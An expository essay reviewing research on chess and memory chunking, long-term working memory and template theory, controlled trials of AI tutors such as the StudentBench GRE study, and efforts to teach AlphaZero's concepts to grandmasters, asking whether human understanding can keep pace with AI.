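The best-known evidence comes from chess. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters consider about as many moves as weaker players do, but think of better ones. Masters could also rebuild a position almost perfectly after looking at it for a few seconds.

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, tested a master, a good amateur (Class A in the American rating system) and a beginner. Each player looked at a position for five seconds, then rebuilt it from memory on an empty board. Some positions came from the middle of real games and had 24 to 26 pieces. Others had pieces placed at random.

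| | Master | Class A player | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces recalled, real positions | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Pieces recalled, random positions (approximate) | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Share recalled when no exchange of pieces was under way | 81% | 49% | 33% |
| Average size of first chunk, in pieces | 3.8 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Average number of chunks | 7.7 | 5.7 | 5.3 |

The chess master recalled four times as many pieces as the beginner from real games but no more from random boards, so he did not simply have a better memory. Chase and Simon concluded that he recognized familiar groups of pieces, or chunks. They identified the chunks by timing the players, who put down a few pieces in quick succession and then paused for more than two seconds. Pieces placed between pauses usually defended each other, stood side by side, or matched in color or type. For pieces separated by a pause, most of these relations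 were no more common than chance would predict. More than three-quarters of the master's chunks belonged to three familiar types: chains of pawns, castled kings with their defenders, and clusters of pieces of one color.

The sample was only three players, but researchers have found the same pattern in go, bridge, electronics and programming. *Skill and Working Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1982) describes an experiment in which the most experienced programmers recalled 18 lines of a real program but only 6 of a scrambled one. Experience made almost no difference to recall of the scrambled program.

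The result for random positions was slightly wrong. Gobet and Simon collected 13 experiments in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (1996) and found that the strongest group recalled more than the weakest in all of them except Chase and Simon's own. The advantage is small, though: an extra 400 points on the Elo scale, the standard rating of chess strength, corresponds to about one more piece recalled from a random board and about five more from a real one.

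Gobet and Simon attribute masters' advantage in remembering random boards to the few familiar patterns that appear on them by accident, since masters know more patterns. These patterns matter because a random board has no overall plan for a master to remember it by, according to the Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo*. The advantage doesn't suggest a larger memory. Gobet and Simon found no evidence that chess players in general do better outside chess, and in a 1927 study, top masters beat other people only on tests that used chess material.

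The master recalled two or three more chunks than the beginner. If experts had the same number of slots and only fit more into each slot, the two players should have recalled about the same number of chunks. Neil Charness later gave players a distracting task between seeing a position and rebuilding it. The task should have pushed the chunks out of short-term memory, but it hardly affected recall, so experts seemed to be keeping them somewhere else.

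### A student who could repeat 82 digits

In May 1978 Chase and Anders Ericsson began training a student known as S.F. to remember digits. An experimenter read him one digit per second, and he repeated the list in order. The next list was one digit longer if he was right and one shorter if he was wrong. He started with an ordinary span of 7 digits. By the fourth day he had reached 8 or 9 and thought he could go no further.

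On the fifth day S.F., a very good long-distance runner, started to remember digits as running times. He remembered 3492 as 3:49.2, close to the world record for the mile. He later used ages for groups that could not be times, so 893 became a very old man of 89.3. Chase and Ericsson (1979), in *A Mnemonic System for Digit Span*, reported that he reached 70 digits after slightly more than 200 hours of practice over 18 months. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980) reported 79 digits after more than 230 hours, and his best result was 82.

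With running times alone, he would have stopped at 28 digits, even if he could hold seven groups of four. He also decided before each list how he would group the digits, starting with a few groups of four, followed by a few groups of three. Later, his plans combined these into larger groups. Each running time had a place in the plan, and he recalled the list by going through the places in order.

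A second trainee shows how much the plan mattered. She coded digits as dates and times, so that 9365342 became September 3, 1965, at 3:42 p.m. At first she improved about as quickly as S.F., but she tried to hold all her codes in mind instead of making a plan. She got stuck at about 18 digits, or four groups, and gave up after about 100 hours.

S.F.'s short-term memory does not seem to have grown. When Chase and Ericsson switched him from digits to letters after three months, his span fell to about six consonants. Even after two years, his codes almost always covered three or four digits each. He was storing the digits in long-term memory instead. If he recited the alphabet as fast as he could for 20 seconds before recalling a list, he lost only the last group of digits.

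Chase and Ericsson saw no sign of a limit to what such practice could achieve. But S.F. gained only about one digit for every three hours of practice. At that pace, going from 7 digits to 14 takes about 22 hours, and going from 35 to 70 takes about 110. A skill that grows at a constant rate can improve for a lifetime and still fall further behind anything that doubles every few months.

### Long-term working memory

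Repeating digits is very different from following a proof, but in 1995 Ericsson and Walter Kintsch argued that experts in many fields do something similar to S.F. while they think. They called this long-term working memory, an expert's trained ability to store task information in long-term memory and quickly retrieve it while working. Hambrick (1998) summarizes their theory.

An expert first encodes what she sees by recognizing it and connecting it to something she already knows, which lets her store it in long-term memory within seconds. Most people cannot do this reliably with unfamiliar material. The expert also attaches the memory to a retrieval cue that will bring it back when she needs it.

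Over years of practice, an expert organizes retrieval cues into a stable arrangement called a retrieval structure. Her working memory then only has to hold the cues for the part of the task she is working on, and she can use them to recall the rest. S.F.'s plan for grouping digits is a simple retrieval structure. J.C., a waiter, used another to memorize dinner orders. He organized them by category and linked each new main course to those already ordered at the table, which helped him keep similar orders apart.

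Ericsson and Kintsch thought ordinary readers do this too. Their evidence came from experiments in which Murray Glanzer and colleagues interrupted people's reading with arithmetic or an unrelated text, then asked questions about what they had read (described in Foroughi et al., 2015). The interruptions slowed people down but did not harm their comprehension. If readers had kept the earlier part of the text only in short-term memory, the arithmetic should have wiped it out. Ericsson and Kintsch concluded that readers had stored it in long-term memory and used the extra time to retrieve it. On their account, good readers use their working memory more efficiently than poor readers but don't have more of it.

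In later experiments, Foroughi's team found that interruptions between paragraphs sometimes did reduce comprehension. Delaney and Ericsson (2016) replied that an interruption can cut readers off from what they have stored, and that they have to regain access to it before continuing. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because the theory can now explain interruptions that reduce comprehension as well as those that don't.

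Oulasvirta (2006) interrupted readers for 30 seconds and found that their memory of the text survived well if they could encode it fast enough. Bellissens and Denhière (2004), in *Retrieval Structure Construction During Reading*, found that people build better retrieval structures for familiar texts. Someone reading an AI-written explanation of an unfamiliar theorem is therefore likely to face the usual limits of working memory, because they don't yet know enough to store the explanation quickly.

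### Template theory

Gobet and Simon had a different explanation for the extra chunks. In *Templates in Chess Memory* (1996), they showed players up to five positions for five seconds each. Players recalled a smaller share of the pieces as the number of positions increased, but strong players still recalled more than the original chunking theory predicted.

Gobet and Simon proposed that experts turn some patterns they see very often into templates, which are large chunks with a fixed core and open slots for details that vary. For example, many positions that arise from the same chess opening have the same pawns in the same places. A master's template could supply the pawns, and she would only have to fill in where the bishops and knights are. She can do this in seconds because the slots already exist in her long-term memory. *Expert Chess Memory*, which repeated Chase and Simon's 1973 experiment,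 found that masters used much larger chunks than the master in the original study, as the theory would suggest.

In both theories, experts can store new information quickly in long-term memory, but the theories differ on how familiar the material has to be. A master with a general retrieval structure for the chessboard could use it for almost any position, but a template helps only if the position resembles ones she has studied, so random boards are a good test. *Five Seconds or Sixty?* concludes that long-term working memory theory predicts better recall of random boards than masters achieve, while a computer model with chunks and templates matches their results. In *Expert Memory*, Gobet compares four theories and also finds that template theory fits best, although he helped devise it. Delaney (2018) sees shortcomings in both theories and thinks researchers need to derive more exact predictions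 from long-term working memory theory before they can compare the two properly.

If the template theory is right, a mathematician's expertise would help her only a little with an AI system's argument that resembles nothing she has studied, just as a chess master's expertise helps only a little with a random board. A general retrieval structure for long arguments might help her even with unfamiliar content. The evidence from chess favors the template theory, but nobody knows whether the theory also holds for mathematics.

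### What each chunk costs

On either theory, the number of slots stays about the same, but the content of each can grow. If a chunk can hold four items, and each of those can be a chunk of four smaller items, five levels are in principle enough to pack 1,024 items into a single chunk. The hopeful view depends on growth like this.

Chunking is limited because a person has to learn each chunk before she can use it. Computer models of chunking assume that storing a new chunk takes about eight seconds. At that rate, she could learn all 10,000 possible groups of four digits in 22 hours, but learning all 100 million groups of eight digits would take about 25 years of study, day and night. Each digit added to the chunks multiplies the study time by ten. Similarly, in the program that Gobet and Simon used to simulate chess players, recall of random positions grew only with the logarithm of the number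 of chunks the program had learned.

Real subjects are easier because most combinations never come up. A chess player can ignore nearly all possible arrangements of pieces and learn the common ones. Even so, the usual estimate is that a master knows about 50,000 chunks, and Hambrick mentions estimates as high as 100,000. These numbers depend heavily on simulations, and Chase and Simon suspected in 1973 that earlier estimates were somewhat too high.

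Simon and Chase estimated elsewhere that a chess player needs about 10,000 hours of practice and study, or about ten years, to reach a high level. That works out to 12 minutes per chunk if the player learns 50,000 chunks, or 6 minutes if she learns 100,000. If she kept learning at the same pace, she would need another ten years to double her stock of chunks and twenty more to double it again. Her understanding could grow faster than the number of chunks if later chunks held more than earlier ones, but study time would still limit how many she could learn.

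If chunks did not transfer, she would also have to start nearly from scratch in each new field. A person who studies for 2,000 hours a year for 50 years has 100,000 hours, enough to become an expert in ten unrelated fields if she does nothing else. S.F.'s result with letters and the ordinary memories of chess masters outside chess suggest that transfer is rare. But transfer may be unusually hard in these cases. Knowing about running times has no obvious use with letters, while mathematicians designed algebra to be useful in many fields. An AI system might help a lot by finding more chunks that are as widely useful as algebra.

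### What AI could change

An AI tutor could choose better chunks for people to learn. The training experiments suggest this can matter a lot, since S.F. reached 82 digits with his system while the woman who relied on dates and times got stuck at 18. Most learners never find a system as good as his, and an AI tutor might give them one on the first day.

Chase and Ericsson taught the system S.F. had invented to another runner, D.D. After about 75 hours, D.D. was ahead of where S.F. had been at the same stage. But after 286 sessions his best result was 68 digits, while S.F. had reached 82 within 264 sessions. D.D.'s early lead seems not to have grown with practice, but with only one trainee, we can't tell whether this was due to the teaching or to differences between the two men.

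The order of practice could help too. D.D. learned the system easily because he already knew the running times it used. An AI tutor that tracked which chunks a learner had mastered could always build new ones from those, and have her review old ones just before she forgot them. This would waste less of her time, but she would still have to learn the same number of chunks.

The largest saving may be in the time it takes to learn each chunk. Storing a chunk takes 8 seconds in the models, but chess players seem to spend 6 to 12 minutes on each one. They use the extra time to find patterns worth learning, relearn those they have forgotten and work out which moves suit each pattern. If AI help could remove all of that, a player could learn 100,000 chunks in 222 hours instead of 10,000 hours, which is 45 times as fast. For 50,000 chunks, learning would be 90 times as fast.

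If understanding grew in proportion to the number of chunks, and the difficulty of machine results doubled every four months, a boost of that size would gain people 22 to 26 months. This estimate is surely too optimistic, because a player who could recognize 100,000 patterns but didn't know how to respond to any of them would not understand chess. A tutor therefore probably can't remove a large part of the 10,000 hours.

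If people continued to learn chunks at a steady rate, choosing chunks better, ordering them better and learning them faster would each give a constant-factor gain. The growth rate would increase only if each new generation of chunks held more than the last and took no longer to learn.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have directly tested whether AI-designed representations give people larger chunks or better retrieval structures than good human teaching. Work on grandmasters who learned new concepts from a chess program comes closest, but it tested the moves they chose and did not measure their chunks.

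### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could recruit people to learn a subject in which none of them has any chunks, such as a newly invented board game or an obscure branch of mathematics. One group would take the best course that human teachers could write. A second would have an AI tutor that used the same notation as the course. A third would have an AI tutor that also designed new notations and chunks and revised them as the learners improved. All three groups would study for the same number of hours.

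Every few months, all participants would take an unaided test. They would look briefly at real and scrambled positions or arguments, then rebuild them from memory. The researchers would use the pauses during rebuilding to measure how many chunks each person recalled and how large the chunks were. Participants would also continue an argument after an interruption and show that they understood it, partly by finding planted errors. A separate test with unrelated letters would show whether anyone's basic memory span had grown, though the research on chess and digit recall gives little reason to expect this.

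The most important measure would be the length of the longest argument each group could rebuild and explain. If the new notations bring a constant-factor gain, the third group's arguments might be twice as long as the second group's after three months and still twice as long after two years. If they bring a growth-rate gain, the ratio should keep rising, perhaps to three and then four. Everyone could then start a second subject to test whether learning the first set of chunks had made the next set easier to learn.

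## Do AI tutors change how fast people learn?

Nobody has yet run an experiment that long on notations designed by AI, but researchers have tested AI tutors in many shorter trials. Most compare the unaided test scores of students who had an AI tutor and students who didn't, after anything from half an hour to two years. These trials are better at measuring how much a tutor raises scores than whether the gain compounds.

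### Bloom's two sigmas

People often judge AI tutors against results that the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom published in 1984. Two of his doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke, had taught schoolchildren probability or mapmaking for three weeks. They randomly assigned each child to an ordinary class of about 30, a mastery learning class of the same size, or a tutor who taught one to three children at a time. In mastery learning, students take a short test after each unit, get help with whatever they missed and take another test before moving on. The average tutored child scored two standard deviations, or two sigmas, above the average of the ordinary class, higher than 98 percent of its students. Bloom asked how schools could achieve the same result at a price they could afford.

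But the tutored children also had mastery learning. The class that had mastery learning without tutors scored one standard deviation above the ordinary class, so tutoring accounts for only about one of the two standard deviations. Even that may overstate tutoring's effect. The computer scientist Kurt VanLehn later pointed out that the tutored children had to score 90 percent on a unit test before moving on, while the mastery class needed only 80.

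Later estimates of the effect of tutoring are much lower than two sigmas. In a 2011 review, VanLehn put the effect of human tutoring at 0.79 SD. Computer tutors of the time reached 0.76 if they checked each step of a student's work, so software was matching human tutors long before language models. Nickow and colleagues pooled randomized trials of tutoring programs in schools and found an effect of 0.29 SD, according to *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026). The gap between the two reviews probably reflects the tests, since a test on exactly what the tutor has just taught usually shows a bigger effect than a broad school exam. An effect of 0.29 SD, which would move an average student to about the 61st percentile, is a more realistic standard for an AI tutor than two sigmas.

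### What the other students were doing

The measured benefit of an AI tutor can be large or close to zero, depending on what researchers compare it with. At Harvard, Kestin and colleagues compared a tutor made for a physics course with good teaching, in a class built around active learning. Students took one lesson each way, in random order. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, report that the students learned about twice as much with the tutor, based on a test right after each lesson. But the students used the tutor for only one lesson, and they could choose how long to spend on it.

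A World Bank trial in Nigeria had a weaker comparison. De Simone and colleagues offered secondary school students six weeks of after-school English sessions, in which teachers guided them through exercises with Microsoft's chatbot Copilot. These students scored 0.23 SD higher in English than students who had no extra sessions. Extra lessons without a chatbot might have helped too, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the AI.

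*Teaching with Gemini* (Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI, 2026) avoided this problem by using the AI in regular lessons. The trial covered 1,763 students in 48 math classes in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, half of the classes kept their usual lessons, while students in the other half spent two of their four weekly periods working in pairs with Google's model Gemini on material their teacher had chosen. The Gemini classes finished 0.258 SD ahead, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 60th. Because the trial had only 48 classes, the estimate is imprecise (95 percent confidence interval: 0.027 to 0.488).

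Students who started out stronger benefited more. Each standard deviation (SD) of starting ability added 0.195 SD to the effect, which implies a gain of about 0.45 SD for a student who began one SD above average and 0.06 SD for one who began one SD below. We would expect this from research on expertise, but the stronger students may simply have been better readers or more used to computers.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) compared AI with human tutors for 165 students in UK schools. Students who got a math question wrong received either a prewritten hint or a text chat with a human tutor or Google's LearnLM model. A human tutor checked every LearnLM message before it went out and approved about three-quarters of them with at most a tiny change.

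| | Prewritten hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with human checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake on the next attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Answered the first question on the next topic correctly | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

LearnLM's lead of 5.5 percentage points over human tutors on the next topic could be chance, since the plausible range is −1.4 to 12.4. The drop from the first row to the second is more informative. Compared with a hint, human tutors were 26 points better at getting students to correct a mistake, but less than 5 points better at preparing them for the next topic. Counting only corrected mistakes would have greatly overstated how much students learned.

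### A tutor that students ignored

The longest trial found one of the smallest effects. Oreopoulos and Low studied students who were behind in math at 18 middle schools in Tennessee over two school years. In randomly chosen grades, these students spent their remedial sessions practicing on the website Khan Academy, where they could open an AI tutor, Khanmigo, with one click. Students in other grades had their usual remedial lessons, which at most of the schools included other practice software. The Khan Academy students gained an extra 0.06 SD per school year on average, and 0.08 in the second year.

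The AI tutor probably had little to do with this. Each hour of practice raised scores by about 0.007 SD, which is between the two figures from a separate study of Khan Academy without Khanmigo, about 0.005 SD on average and 0.009 SD in classrooms that used the site most efficiently. Nearly all the students tried Khanmigo, but the median student wrote to it in only 17 percent of the sessions in which she made a mistake. Of the messages students sent, 39 percent were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, and only about one in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically, but students wrote to it no more often than before.

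An AI tutor may fail to speed up learning because the student isn't willing to make the effort. For most people, this may be a tighter limit than working memory or the quality of the tutor's explanations. But a mathematician who badly wants to understand a proof would presumably ask more questions than a 12-year-old in a remedial class.

Contractor and Reyes calculate an average effect of 0.19 SD across 14 other experiments on AI and learning, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.29. This effect is somewhat below the average for human tutoring programs and about a tenth of Bloom's two sigmas.

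### Doing the work or teaching it

An AI system can also hold students back by doing their thinking for them. Bastani and colleagues gave high school students in Turkey access to GPT-4 while they practiced math. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17 percent worse on a later exam taken without AI. Another group, whose chatbot gave teacher-written hints instead of answers, did 127 percent better in practice and about as well on the exam as the students without AI. Practice scores with the AI were therefore a poor measure of what students had learned.

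Contractor and Reyes found that unrestricted access to AI can help. They gave 211 American undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who were free to use AI scored 0.28 SD higher on an unaided test right afterward. A week later they were 0.21 SD ahead, though this difference could be due to chance. Some of the immediate gain may have come from cheating, because it falls to 0.15 SD after excluding students who admitted breaking the rules.

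Both groups had the same amount of time, so this trial measures the speed of learning more directly than most. During the 35-minute session, students without AI improved by 1.02 SD. Access to AI added another 0.28 SD, so students who had it learned about 1.3 times as much. If a tutor raised the difficulty of the results a mathematician can follow by the same ratio, and the difficulty of the results doubled every four months, she could keep up for about six weeks longer.

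The benefit seemed to depend on how students used the AI. Contractor and Reyes read the chat logs and found that 61 percent of AI users worked with it, mostly by asking for explanations, while 9 percent had it do the work and 27 percent did both. Essays from students who had the AI do the work were rated 1.5 SD higher than essays from students without AI. When they wrote another essay a week later without help, this advantage was gone, and they scored 0.24 SD below the students without AI on the test. Those who had asked for explanations were still 0.24 SD ahead.

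This comparison is weak on its own, because students chose how to use the AI and the 9 percent is probably fewer than ten people. Experiments that steer learners toward one kind of use provide better evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments, including the Turkish one. In four, steering students toward learning raised their later scores by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations.

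Students who had worked without AI overestimated how much it would have helped them. They guessed that it would have raised their score on the second test by 25.5 percentage points, but the actual effect was 3.9 points.

### StudentBench

Unlike these trials, StudentBench compared more capable AI models with less capable ones, so it is the most relevant to whether AI help improves as the models do. Northcutt and colleagues, who also proposed recursive human self-improvement, ran it in the summer of 2026 with 2,383 adults, mostly between 18 and 24.

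The participants prepared for the GRE, an exam that many American graduate schools use to select students. Each took a 27-question test in either math or verbal reasoning and spent about five minutes reviewing the mistakes. Each was then randomly assigned to spend the next hour in a text chat with an AI tutor, on a video call with an expert human tutor, or watching videos unrelated to the exam. Afterward, they took a second test without help, with different questions on the same skills.

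To make the tests fair, Northcutt and colleagues used new questions, written with help from people who had written questions for the real exam, which the models could not have seen in training. About half of the participants took the two tests in the opposite order, in case one was harder. No tutor, human or AI, saw the second test beforehand. All the AI tutors worked from the same brief instructions and chose the topics, their order and the practice problems themselves.

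Participants who watched the unrelated videos still improved by 7.8 percentage points, presumably because they had reviewed their mistakes and knew the format. AI tutoring added another 6.2 points and human tutoring another 7.0. Scores on the first test had a standard deviation of about 20 points, so an hour with an AI tutor raised scores by roughly 0.3 SD more than the videos did.

When Northcutt and colleagues compared the two kinds of tutoring directly, AI came out 0.58 points behind. They describe the two as equivalent, which in statistics means that the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen margin, here 4.09 points in either direction. The 90 percent confidence interval for the difference ran from −2.18 to 1.03, well within that margin. In math alone, AI tutors were 0.9 points ahead and equivalence held. In the verbal section they were 2.2 points behind, and the trial did not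 establish equivalence because the interval reached −4.3, beyond that section's margin of 3.9.

The 4.09-point margin is generous. Human tutoring beat the videos by 7 points, so a tutor that provided less than half of that benefit could still fall within the margin.

This affects Northcutt and colleagues' most striking claim, that Gemma 4 31B, a small model from Google, is equivalent to human tutors at one 918th of the cost per point gained. That figure assumes a human tutor charges $75 an hour, while an hour with Gemma cost less than 7 cents. Gemma's students gained 1.1 points less than those with human tutors, and the interval ran from −3.9 to 1.8, so Gemma only just passed the equivalence test. Six of the 12 AI tutors tested this way passed, and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests. Gemma clearly taught people something, but its benefit may have been anywhere from less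 than half of a human tutor's to somewhat more than a human tutor's.

The comparison also includes only 140 sessions with a human tutor, with nine tutors in each section. Many of these sessions shared a tutor or a student, so they provide much less independent evidence than 140 separate cases would. Northcutt and colleagues still found equivalence when they left out participants who had done both sections, and when they left out each human tutor in turn. They did not find it in either section when they used a simpler calculation that grouped students by tutor but did not adjust for their starting scores.

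### Whether stronger models teach better

The 12 AI tutors that taught both sections ranged from small, cheap models to some of the most capable ones available that summer. Their students gained the following amounts, after adjustment for starting scores:

| Tutor | Gain in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, extra-high reasoning | 16.0 | 13.7–18.4 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 15.7 | 13.4–17.9 |
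| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.4 | 13.1–17.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14.3 | 11.8–16.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 14.1 | 12.0–16.2 |
| Opus 4.8, reasoning off | 13.6 | 11.3–16.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.5 | 11.1–15.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 13.1 | 10.7–15.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 13.0 | 10.9–15.0 |
| Opus 5 | 12.6 | 9.8–15.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 12.2 | 9.8–14.5 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 12.1 | 9.7–14.5 |
| Human tutors | 14.9 | 12.4–17.3 |
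| Unrelated videos | 7.8 | 5.8–9.7 |

The top tutor beat the videos by about 8 points and the bottom one by about 4. If all 12 tutors had taught equally well, chance would produce differences at least this large about three times in four, so the gap is little evidence that they differed in teaching ability.

The order doesn't follow the models' general ability very closely either. Opus 5 is the successor to Opus 4.8, yet its students gained less. Students' gains with Gemini's Flash models went from 14.3 to 12.1 and back up to 14.1 over three versions. GPT-5.5 Pro was the most expensive tutor, at $21.24 per session. It cost more than 300 times as much as Gemma, but its students gained only 2.6 points more, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across the 12 tutors, the correlation between cost and learning was 0.38, too weak to mean much with so few tutors.

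Still, StudentBench doesn't rule out that stronger models teach better. Each tutor had about 160 sessions, and the confidence intervals suggest that the trial could reliably detect a difference between two particular tutors only if it was at least 4 to 5 points, or about three-quarters of the total benefit of AI tutoring. The trial would probably have missed a difference between two models if one taught a third better than the other.

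Expert tutors, by contrast, saw clear differences between the models. In a second study, 51 of them compared pairs of lesson plans without knowing which model had written them, and tended to prefer those from the Opus models. But Opus 5, which did very well with the experts, came tenth out of 12 for how much its students learned. Northcutt and colleagues also counted how often tutors showed six good teaching habits, such as asking students to explain their reasoning. The human tutors scored lowest, even though their students learned about as much as anyone's. Spoken and typed lessons are hard to compare this way, but the qualities that experts and researchers recognize as good teaching seemed to predict little about how much people learned in an hour.

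Northcutt and colleagues suspect that faster replies helped weaker models make up for poorer lessons. GPT-5.5 Pro typically took 31 seconds to reply, and GPT-5.4 mini took about 2. In math, each extra ten seconds of waiting was associated with about five fewer messages from the student. Students who sent more messages solved more practice problems, and those who solved more gained more. These are only correlations, and overall, students with slower tutors did not gain less on average.

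A simpler explanation is that the material was easy for all the models. GRE math goes no further than a second course in high school algebra. Students disputed about 11 percent of GPT-5.4 mini's answers to its own math problems, the highest rate of any tutor, yet even this model was evidently good enough at the math to teach it. Extra ability may add little once a tutor has mastered the subject. It could matter more for teaching a new theorem, because a weak model may be unable to follow the proof.

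According to the earlier argument, people can keep pace with machines only if the understanding they gain from AI help grows at least in proportion to AI ability. StudentBench found no sign of this relationship for high school material, and it could not have tested for it in research.

### What StudentBench left out

The participants took the second test right after the lesson, so nobody knows how much they remembered a month later. No group spent the hour on practice problems alone, so the trial can't separate the tutor's effect from the effect of practice. The Tennessee results suggest that practice could account for much of the gain.

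Northcutt and colleagues also excluded people who barely used their AI tutor, for example by sending fewer than three messages. Adding them back hardly changed the comparison with human tutors. But the participants had volunteered for a paid study and had nothing else to do for an hour. Khanmigo's record suggests that AI tutors would do worse with students who can ignore them. The company Handshake AI ran and paid for the trial, and has released the data and code so others can check the results.

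### A higher score is not a higher growth rate

An effect size compares two groups at one moment, so it can show that one group is ahead but not whether its lead will grow. Imagine a student who learns 10 units of math each term without a tutor. Three tutors could each bring her to 13 units after the first term and have very different effects later:

| | After 1 term | After 5 terms | After 15 terms |
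|---|---|---|---|
| No tutor | 10 | 50 | 150 |
| A head start, then the usual pace | 13 | 53 | 153 |
| Always 30 percent faster | 13 | 65 | 195 |
| 30 percent faster at first, with the pace rising 10 percent each term | 13 | 79 | 413 |

If scores had a standard deviation of 12 units, a trial that ended after one term would find an effect size of 0.25 for all three tutors, but only the last tutor produces a growth-rate gain. The tutor who always makes the student learn 30 percent faster produces a constant-factor gain, because after any number of terms the student knows 1.3 times as much as she would have without the tutor. Her lead still grows from 3 units to 45, so a widening lead wouldn't prove that the gain compounds.

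Effect sizes from different tests can't fill this gap, because a gain of one standard deviation may represent far more learning on one test than on another. *Teaching with Gemini* equates its gain of 0.258 SD with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. By the same conversion, the American undergraduates who spent 35 minutes reading about gene editing without AI would have made five to seven years of progress, even though they had learned only some facts about one topic and were tested only on that topic.

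The Tennessee trial is the only one of these that lasted long enough to give some indication of whether the effect grows over time. The effect rose from 0.02 SD in the first year to 0.08 in the second. This is weak evidence of compounding, because students also practiced for nearly twice as many hours in the second year, and the difference between the years could be due to chance. Within the second year, students who had just started with the program gained 0.22 SD, while those who had already used it for a year gained 0.09. If the program had taught students how to learn, the experienced ones should have gained more. Oreopoulos and Low treat this result as exploratory, partly because students who did well could leave remedial math, so those still there after a year may have been the ones the program helped least.

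### What would show faster growth

As with AI-designed notations, a ratio between the groups that kept rising over several years of unaided tests on new material would indicate a growth-rate gain. Researchers would also have to find out why, since the learners could be getting better at learning or the tutors better at teaching.

Northcutt and colleagues explain that long studies are difficult partly because AI models become outdated before researchers can publish the results. A longer trial could use this turnover by giving one group the same AI tutor throughout and another group the newest tutor available, while a third group practices without a tutor. Gemma would suit the first group because it is an open model, so anyone can keep a copy after its maker has released a newer one. New people would join all three groups each year.

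If the group with the unchanging tutor kept increasing its relative lead over the practice group, the learners themselves would be getting faster. If the group with the newest tutor pulled ahead of the group with the unchanging one, newer models would be teaching better. If the newcomers learned as fast with the newest tutor as people who had used AI tutors for three years, experience with AI would not have made anyone a faster learner.

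The trial would need about 1,570 people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD, or somewhat fewer if the researchers adjusted for earlier scores. Detecting a difference of 0.05 SD would take four times as many. Some of the lessons should cover material that the old tutor can barely handle, because a stronger model would have little chance to teach high school algebra better.

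## Can experts learn what superhuman game programs know?

A stronger tutor's advantage is visible only if its students still have a lot to learn. In chess and Go, even world champions do, because programs have played better than any person for years. Tournament players aren't allowed to consult a program during a game, so every game tests how well they play unaided. Game records also go back much further than those of any tutoring trial.

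### Finding a concept inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) that its neural network had nevertheless developed many concepts that human players use. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't, then tried to teach them to grandmasters.

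AlphaZero's network estimates who is winning and which moves look promising, and a search then plays out possible continuations before the program picks a move. Each layer of the network turns the position into a list of numbers. Schut and colleagues searched two layers for concepts, each of which produces 16,384 numbers.

They treat a concept as a direction in the space of these lists, given by a set of weights, one for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in a position.

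To find the weights, they started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart in strength, preferred different moves. Such a disagreement suggests that the program learned the relevant idea late. They then compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with worse lines it had considered. If z⁺ is the list of numbers at some step of the chosen line and z⁻ is the list at the same step of a worse one, the weights v must satisfy v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step. Many sets of weights satisfy this condition, so a computer picks the one whose weights have the smallest total size, which makes most of them zero. For plans that prevent something, they reversed the inequality.

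Suppose a layer had only three numbers, (2, 5, 1) after the chosen move and (2, 1, 4) after a worse one. The weights (0, 1, 0) would score the chosen move 5 and the other 1, so the second number might represent the concept behind the choice. In AlphaZero, the same weights have to favor the chosen line at several steps and over several rejected lines, which rules out many accidental patterns.

Schut and colleagues then filtered the candidates by whether another program could learn them, which removed 97.6 percent. For each concept, they looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished one in fewer than a fifth of the positions that illustrated it. They trained this earlier version, the student, on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. It improved much more than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through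 a small set of examples, it reached a level on the test positions that AlphaZero had needed 10,000 to 250,000 training steps to reach by playing itself.

They also wanted concepts that were new to people, so they recorded the network's numbers for positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the numbers for AlphaZero's games. That removed another 27.1 percent, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 candidates. A concept passes this filter even if the reconstruction from AlphaZero's games is only slightly more accurate, so passing doesn't prove that no person ever had the idea.

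### Four grandmasters

Describing such a concept might require new words, so Schut and colleagues taught it with puzzles. Each puzzle was a position in which AlphaZero's move matched the concept's weights, and that move was the solution.

Four top grandmasters, who all hold or have held world championship titles, each tried to solve about four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles alongside the continuations AlphaZero had calculated, with no explanation in words and no hint about which puzzles belonged together. Finally, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts.

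| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

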